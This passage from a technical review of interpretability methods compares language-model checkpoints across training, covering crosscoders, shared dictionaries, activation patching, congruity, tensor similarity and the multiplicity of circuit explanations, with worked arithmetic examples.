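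If the probe succeeds at the middle checkpoint, the decoder norm there helps explain the small effect. A large norm would mean that the feature is present but later layers make little use of it for agreement, though they might use it for something else. A norm near zero would mean that the crosscoder had missed the pattern or put it in another feature. The researcher should then look for a feature that fires on "man" and has a large decoder norm only at 4 billion tokens. Feature 7489, which responds to the singular noun "woman", has a milder dip, with shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. The middle checkpoint may therefore process such nouns differently, but two features aren't enough to establish this.

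Other measurements make "present but unused" plausible. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) trained new probes for 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. It also measured how much of the next-token loss gradient lay in each probe's directions, compared with random directions and with a probe trained on random labels. Probe accuracy usually kept rising through training, but for some concepts the gradient measure peaked, fell and rose again.

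A concept can therefore stay readable while the loss temporarily becomes less sensitive to it. Lower sensitivity doesn't mean the model has stopped using the concept, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, not the effect of removing the concept. As with Xun's probes, the directions may also have differed between checkpoints.

He et al. found that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the last hidden state, while the model's choice of verb was no better than chance. They found a similar early gap in Pythia-1B. Bayazit et al.'s first checkpoint seems to be from the same step, so the effects they measured there depend on an unembedding matrix that was still changing. A small effect at that checkpoint would be poor evidence that a feature was absent.

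### Language-specific and cross-lingual features

In BLOOM-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. Several features that mattered most at the first checkpoint responded to only one or a few languages. Feature 7122, for example, detects the main verb in English, and its share falls from 0.78 at the first checkpoint to 0.14 at the second and 0.07 at the third. At later checkpoints, the model relied more on features that work across languages, such as detectors for proper nouns.

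English, French, Spanish and Portuguese had slightly fewer of their ten most important features for agreement in common at 55 billion tokens than earlier in training, but clearly more at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and most of those Hindi shared responded to punctuation or brackets.

Bayazit and colleagues describe the language-specific features as merging into cross-lingual ones, but the results would also fit a simpler history in which the model formed new cross-lingual features and stopped relying on the old ones. Some cross-lingual features were already important at the first checkpoint. One that detects relative pronouns in five languages has shares of 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32. If language-specific detectors for the same pronouns also existed at 6 billion tokens, their later loss would not be a merger.

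To show that features merged during training, a researcher would need to trace particular ones. For example, if an English detector and a French detector merged, both should lose their effect as one later feature gains it, and that feature should fire where either detector did. Removing the later feature should hurt the model's performance in both languages. Blocking the two early detectors during training would show whether the later feature depended on them to form.

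A crosscoder can also hide a merger by keeping two separate features. The English and French detectors might each remain a feature shared across checkpoints, with its own activation, while their decoder directions converge. The cosine similarity between those directions would be low at the first checkpoint and close to 1 at the last. Counting features that appear or disappear would miss this change, so researchers should also compare the directions of different features within each checkpoint.

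### What a shared index buys and costs

He and colleagues applied the same idea to weights instead of activations. The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and they fitted one sparse dictionary to every row at 32 checkpoints. Each row keeps the same position at every checkpoint, much like a head, so they didn't have to match rows across checkpoints. The method also doesn't require running text through the model.

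They compared this shared dictionary with 32 SAEs that they had trained separately, one per checkpoint, on Pythia-160M. Each dictionary had 8,192 features.

| | Shared dictionary | Separate SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the rows explained | 78% | 73–82% |
| Features used per row | about 204 | 925–1,150 |
| Adjustable weights | 403 million | 12.6 million each |
| Same feature number across checkpoints | yes | no |

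The shared dictionary explained about as much as the separate ones with far fewer features per row. It was also no larger than the 32 separate SAEs combined, since 32 times 12.6 million is 403 million. The comparison is slightly uneven because the shared dictionary trained for 300 passes over the rows and the separate ones for 100. He and colleagues did not match features between the separate SAEs, so their results don't show how many of the shared dictionary's links a matching procedure would have found.

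The main drawback of the shared index is that a feature's history depends on which other checkpoints are in the dictionary. In Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early in training and then decayed. When He et al. fitted another dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of its features had this history. The shorter period does not explain the difference, because 25% of the original features still showed the decay when measured only from step 256 onwards. Including checkpoints near initialisation had changed which features the dictionary found, even though the model was the same. Ge et al.'s initialisation features come from a crosscoder that also includes many such checkpoints, so they need the same control.

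How persistent the features appear also depends on the sparsity penalty. The table gives the share of features with each history in dictionaries of 8,192 features fitted to Pythia-160M.

| Sparsity weight | Early, then decaying | Persistent | Late to emerge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

A researcher could report that almost no features persisted or that most did, depending on the strength of the penalty. At the weakest penalty, five dictionaries with different seeds gave nearly the same shares, so comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem. The dictionaries with stronger penalties were fitted separately with a slightly different training loss, but the shares also change steadily with the penalty within that set. He et al. therefore treat the shares only as a rough description. The period of greatest change depended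 much less on the penalty, and 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries placed it between steps 512 and 1,600.

A shared dictionary can also spread the effects of a damaged checkpoint. He and colleagues' Pythia-1B series includes step 116,000, where Wang, Tang and Qi found weights that appear to come from another run. He and colleagues note as an anomaly that the dictionary fits the rows less well around that step. Each row's feature activations sum inputs from all 32 checkpoints, so the faulty weights also influence the features at the other 31. If each checkpoint had its own SAE, the faulty weights would affect only the features at step 116,000.

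## Testing whether two checkpoints run the same computation

Heads and features can correspond across two checkpoints even if the later checkpoint computes its answers differently. The clearest cases come from tiny networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers have worked out most of what these networks do.

### One sum, two algorithms

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learn such sums. The networks get every training sum right early on but unseen sums only much later, a pattern called "grokking". A network first memorises the training sums, then forms an algorithm that treats addition as rotation round a circle, and finally discards what it memorised. Training accuracy can stay perfect while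 the network switches from memorisation to the algorithm.

Accuracy on unseen sums is also a poor guide to when the change happens. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the rotation algorithm form before performance on unseen sums improves, because noise from the memorised answers hampers the algorithm at first. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) isolates the algorithm's contribution by projecting the logits onto the wave patterns the algorithm produces. The paper hypothesises that only the algorithm and memorisation matter, in which case the remainder reflects memorisation.

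Two networks can also get every sum right using different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named two such algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers on a circle. For sums modulo 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which a network can do by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(240^\circ+180^\circ) = \cos 240^\circ\cos 180^\circ - \sin 240^\circ\sin 180^\circ = 0.5$$

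The matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. The cosine and sine are the coordinates of 60°, the angle for 2. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(60^\circ - 30^\circ c)$, which is highest at $c = 2$.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The doubling is needed because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For 1 + 1, the midpoint is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°.

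The difference shows in how strongly each algorithm favours the right answer. If $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the Pizza score for answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\ \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

The Clock score lacks the first factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but zero for 7 + 1, because 7 and 1 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different spacings. The two algorithms give the same final answers, but a researcher could tell them apart by comparing the scores for pairs that are close together on a circle with those for pairs that are nearly opposite.

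In these toy experiments, networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied network width and attention strength. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can also run several algorithms in parallel. Two checkpoints might therefore contain the same algorithms and differ only in how much each algorithm contributes to the output.

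Whether Clock and Pizza count as different also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only whole number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4.

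An apparent difference between algorithms can also come from the analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found this in networks that learn modular multiplication. They had seemed to use every frequency, a messier method than that of networks that learn addition, because earlier researchers had used a decomposition suited to addition. A decomposition suited to multiplication shows a simple method, in which the network represents each number by an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so their product is $3^6$, which is 1.

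### Patching one checkpoint into another

The least demanding test copies a single component's output from one checkpoint into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, to compare a base language model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking, such as tracking which box holds which object. The base model's circuit was still present in the fine-tuned models and worked the same way, but their circuits also included additional components. The paper covers only this task and leaves what happens during fine-tuning to future work.

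To use the method on two pretraining checkpoints, a researcher should run them on different sentences. If both process the same sentence, the late checkpoint may still give the right answer after the patch because its answer doesn't depend on the patched component. She could instead run the early checkpoint on a sentence whose answer is "Mary" and the late checkpoint on one whose answer is "John", then replace the output of a name-mover in the late checkpoint with the output of its counterpart in the early checkpoint. If the late checkpoint shifts towards "Mary", it is using the name information in the early activation.

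The researcher also needs to know how large a shift to expect. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is −3 without a patch. Patching in the late checkpoint's own activation from the "Mary" sentence raises this difference to 1, and patching in the early checkpoint's raises it to 0. The early activation therefore produces three quarters of the shift that the late one does.

A successful patch shows that the two components write similar information in a form that the late model can use. It doesn't show that they compute it in the same way. One might copy the name after "and" while the other copies the name that occurs only once, and both can give "Mary". The researcher therefore has to patch the earlier steps of the procedure too, on sentences where these rules give different names. She should also patch from the late checkpoint into the early one, because the early checkpoint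 might write a signal that its own later layers don't yet use.

A failed patch is harder to interpret because the model's internal coordinates may have rotated during training. If the early checkpoint represents "Mary" as (1, 0) and the late one represents it as (0, 1), the patch fails even though both encode the same name. Stecher and colleagues' transplanted decoder directions may have failed for this reason.

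The researcher can try to correct for the drift by fitting a rotation from the early activations to the late ones and applying it before the patch. In the example, a quarter turn would make the patch work. She should fit the rotation on ordinary text rather than the test sentences, because a flexible map fitted to the task could learn to supply the right name itself. As a control, she can fit a rotation from the untrained model. If that patch also works, the map is doing the computation.

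If the patch still fails after the rotation, the checkpoints may encode different information, or the same information in forms that no rotation can align. The failure is stronger evidence of a difference between the checkpoints if the same rotation makes patches of other components work.

### Interpretive equivalence

Patching tests one component at a time, and the researcher has to know which component to patch. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models use the same algorithm on a task, a relation they call interpretive equivalence. Their approach doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down.

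An interpretation, in their sense, is a simplified causal model of a circuit. Its variables summarise groups of the circuit's variables, and changing a variable in the circuit must have the effect that the simplified model predicts. An implementation is any circuit that the interpretation describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if their sets of implementations are the same, and approximately equivalent if

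$$d_H(\mathcal I_1, \mathcal I_2) < \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal I_1$ and $\mathcal I_2$ are the sets and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance. To find this distance, one takes the member of either set that is furthest from the other set and measures how far away it is. For the sets {0, 1} and {0, 1, 5}, the distance is 4, because 5 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour in the first set. So two interpretations can be far apart even if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

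Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They create variants of a model by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task, so the variants should still use the same algorithm. They then measure how well a linear transformation can map one variant's hidden activations to another's, in each direction. Linear transformations include rotations, so coordinates that drift between checkpoints are less of a problem here than in patching.

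Let $p_1$ be the probability that two variants of model 1 are closer to each other than one of them is to a variant of model 2. Let $p_2$ be the same probability with the models exchanged. The estimate of equivalence, called congruity, is

$$1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

| Arrangement of the variants | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Congruity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two models' variants are thoroughly mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
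| Each model's variants form a separate group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1's variants form a tight group amid widely scattered variants of model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which gives the two models perfect congruity even though they are easy to tell apart. This could happen if one checkpoint had more components that don't matter for the task, since altering them would scatter its variants more widely. Researchers should therefore report $p_1$ and $p_2$ as well as the congruity.

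The opposite error can occur if the variants barely differ from the models they came from. Each variant would then be closest to its own model, and congruity would be near 0 even if both models used the same algorithm. To check for this, she can vary how many components she alters and see whether the result holds.

### What congruity detected

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on models whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They devised six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count or look for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. The models had 2 to 6 layers, and all were at least 96% accurate.

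Congruity was high between models running the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so intermediate values may indicate that two algorithms are related.

The second experiment used the John and Mary task on GPT-2 and Pythia models. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by patching heads outside the known circuit, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. The low congruity between families matches earlier circuit studies, including one by Tigges and colleagues, that found Pythia and GPT-2 solve the task somewhat differently.

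But the two families also differ in their training text and architecture. Either difference could make their activations less alike, so the experiment can't show that the algorithm was responsible. Two pairs also broke the pattern. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva measured the congruity between two tasks within GPT-2, labelling words by part of speech and predicting the next word in ordinary text. Congruity was higher when the next token was a closing bracket or sentence-ending punctuation, but it was 0.48 even over all predicted tokens, so a moderate score means little without a baseline.

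None of these experiments compared checkpoints from one training run. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their congruity could be high for reasons that have little to do with the task. A researcher could estimate how much of the congruity comes from this similarity by measuring it between the same two checkpoints on a task whose circuit is known to have changed.

### The assumptions behind congruity

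The method assumes that altering an unimportant component preserves the algorithm. This assumption can fail when components are redundant, since two heads may each look unimportant even if altering both would change how the model solves the task.

The choice of alterations also determines what counts as the same algorithm. If the researcher alters only components outside the circuit, she tests for a more specific algorithm than if she also replaces parts of the circuit with others that do the same job. Sun and Toneva prove that the researcher must fix some level of detail, because otherwise any two models with the same outputs on a task would count as equivalent.

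Their theory also requires that the models' outputs differ by a limited amount and that a small change to a circuit causes only a proportionally small change in its activations. In addition, the activations have to reveal approximately everything that the distance between circuits measures. Under these conditions, they show that

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

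where $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between interpretations and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the two models' activations. Each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of one interpretation, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering circuits from activations. Each $\delta$ measures how far a model's layers and its outputs are from predicting one another linearly, and $\Delta$ limits the difference between the models' outputs.

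Loose interpretations make this guarantee weak. If each set of implementations spans a distance of 5 and the activations differ by only 0.1, the interpretations could still be more than 10 apart.

Sun and Toneva also give a lower bound meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations, but as stated it can't rule out equivalence between any two models. The bound is above zero only when $d_{\text{repr}}$ exceeds $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, and a lemma in the paper's appendix shows that this never happens. The evidence that low congruity indicates different algorithms comes from the experiments, especially the one with known algorithms.

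### Tensor similarity

Every test described so far depends on the inputs the researcher chose. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) compares models using only their weights, which allows a stronger guarantee for a restricted class of networks.

Comparing weights directly fails because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a small layer takes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. With weights (1, 0) for the first sum and (0, 1) for the second, it computes $x_1 x_2$. Swapping the two sets of weights gives $x_2 x_1$, which is the same function, but the cosine between the old and new weights is 0.

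Tensor similarity avoids this by combining the weights into one array of coefficients, a tensor, and averaging over orders of multiplication that make no difference. In the example, both versions become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their similarity is 1. In general, for two models with outputs $A(x)$ and $B(x)$, the score is

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\mathbb E[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[\|A(x)\|^2]\ \mathbb E[\|B(x)\|^2]}}$$

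where $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The researcher doesn't need to draw any inputs, because she can calculate these averages exactly from the weights. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 only if one model's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

The calculation works only for networks built from additions and multiplications. Their MLPs multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a function such as ReLU. Their attention heads multiply two attention patterns and omit the softmax, which normally turns scores into proportions. Pythia and nearly all other current language models aren't built this way. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that networks of this kind perform about as well as standard ones, but researchers can't convert an existing model into one.

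Even where it applies, the basic guarantee concerns the function a model computes, not the steps it takes. A single-layer comparison would give two different algorithms a score of 1 if their outputs were identical on every possible input. A comparison of Clock and Pizza networks might score below 1, because tensor similarity also covers inputs that don't represent valid sums, on which the two algorithms can disagree.

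For deeper networks, the layer-by-layer calculation ignores exchanges within each layer but not every rearrangement of the whole network. One network might compute $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and another $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$. These are the same function, but the calculation gives a similarity of 0 because the intermediate products differ. That could help a researcher who cares about the steps, but a low score for a deep network doesn't prove that the functions differ.

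### Tensor similarity across training

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113 and compared its checkpoints with one another. The checkpoints fell into three groups, corresponding to initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept reorganising after it had begun to get every unseen sum right, which accuracy alone would not have shown. The frequencies of its waves settled only near the end of training.

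In another experiment, they trained a network to recognise photographed house numbers, then taught it to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so for 96% of such images, while its accuracy on unseen ordinary images stayed at 81%. The table shows how sharply each measure separated the checkpoints before this change from those after it. Each figure is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

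| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond worked best, but it requires the researcher to already know about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and linked it to the right digit. It did not identify which components caused the change, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments are stronger evidence for detection than for attribution.

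The largest test used 101 checkpoints of a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into distinct periods, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

Covering every input can also be a disadvantage, because some differences never matter in use. In a simple task with four input numbers, tensor similarity had correlations above 0.9 with output similarity for eight of nine kinds of input. For the ninth, the correlation was only 0.61. One of the four numbers was always −10 in those inputs, so much of the network had no influence on its outputs, but tensor similarity still included those weights.

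### Several explanations for one network

Patching and similar tests can show whether an explanation fits both checkpoints, but not whether a different explanation would fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly all possible explanations.

Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of the ways to build XOR from simpler operations are:

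- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

The researchers first looked for circuits, then for interpretations of them. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right on their own. On average, each had about 536 interpretations in which every neuron's activations matched a logical operation, for a total of 45,543.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes A OR B if a researcher treats activations of 1 and 2 as "true", but A AND B if she treats only 2 as "true". Both labels fit the neuron's activations, and examining later neurons may not settle which is right.

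Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. They tested each match by changing the neurons' activations. For example, in the first formula above, A OR B is false when both inputs are 0, and changing that step to true changes the formula's output from 0 to 1. Giving the matching neurons the activations they have when A OR B is true should then also change the network's output to 1. The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 matches that passed every such test, including some for each algorithm.

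In these counts, Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A researcher who claims only that the algorithm persisted could accept both. But the two formulas are different algorithms, and one network passed the test for each.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logical operations reduced the number, up to about four operations. Language models are much larger but also do far more tasks, so these results don't predict how many explanations a language model would have.

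The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Wang and colleagues identified two faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, and repeated circuit searches in Pythia gave varying results, which suggests that circuits aren't unique in language models either.

### What can still be said about persistence

Suppose two algorithms both pass the usual tests at the early checkpoint, but only the first passes at the late one. A researcher who tested only the first would report that the mechanism stayed the same, while one who tested only the second would report that it was lost, even though both applied the tests correctly.

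They could still agree that something changed, because the late checkpoint fails a test that the early one passed. Non-uniqueness is a problem for claims about *which* algorithm a model runs. It is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints with the same tests, and no problem if their weights are identical.

One way to address the problem is to use stricter tests for explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since needing one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and to include a reason for leaving any component out, or testing each explanation by several independent criteria. Stricter tests would eliminate some candidates, but nobody has shown that they would leave only one.

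Sun and Toneva respond differently, by comparing whole families of implementations instead of individual circuits. If many circuits fit one algorithm, it then doesn't matter which one a search finds. But the answer still depends on the chosen level of detail, as it does for Clock and Pizza.

A researcher may also decide she doesn't need a unique explanation. If she wants to predict how the model will respond to an intervention, any explanation that does so reliably at both checkpoints is enough. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The choice of explanation matters more if she wants to rely on it for inputs she hasn't tested, because two explanations that have agreed on every test so far may give different predictions for those inputs.

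A researcher who claims that a mechanism persisted should therefore say which rival explanations her tests ruled out. For the John and Mary task, she might report that the three-step procedure predicts the effects of her patches at both checkpoints, and that the rule of copying the name after "and" fails to predict them at either. Unless she tested sentences for which the two rules make different predictions, she can say only that the model kept giving the right name.
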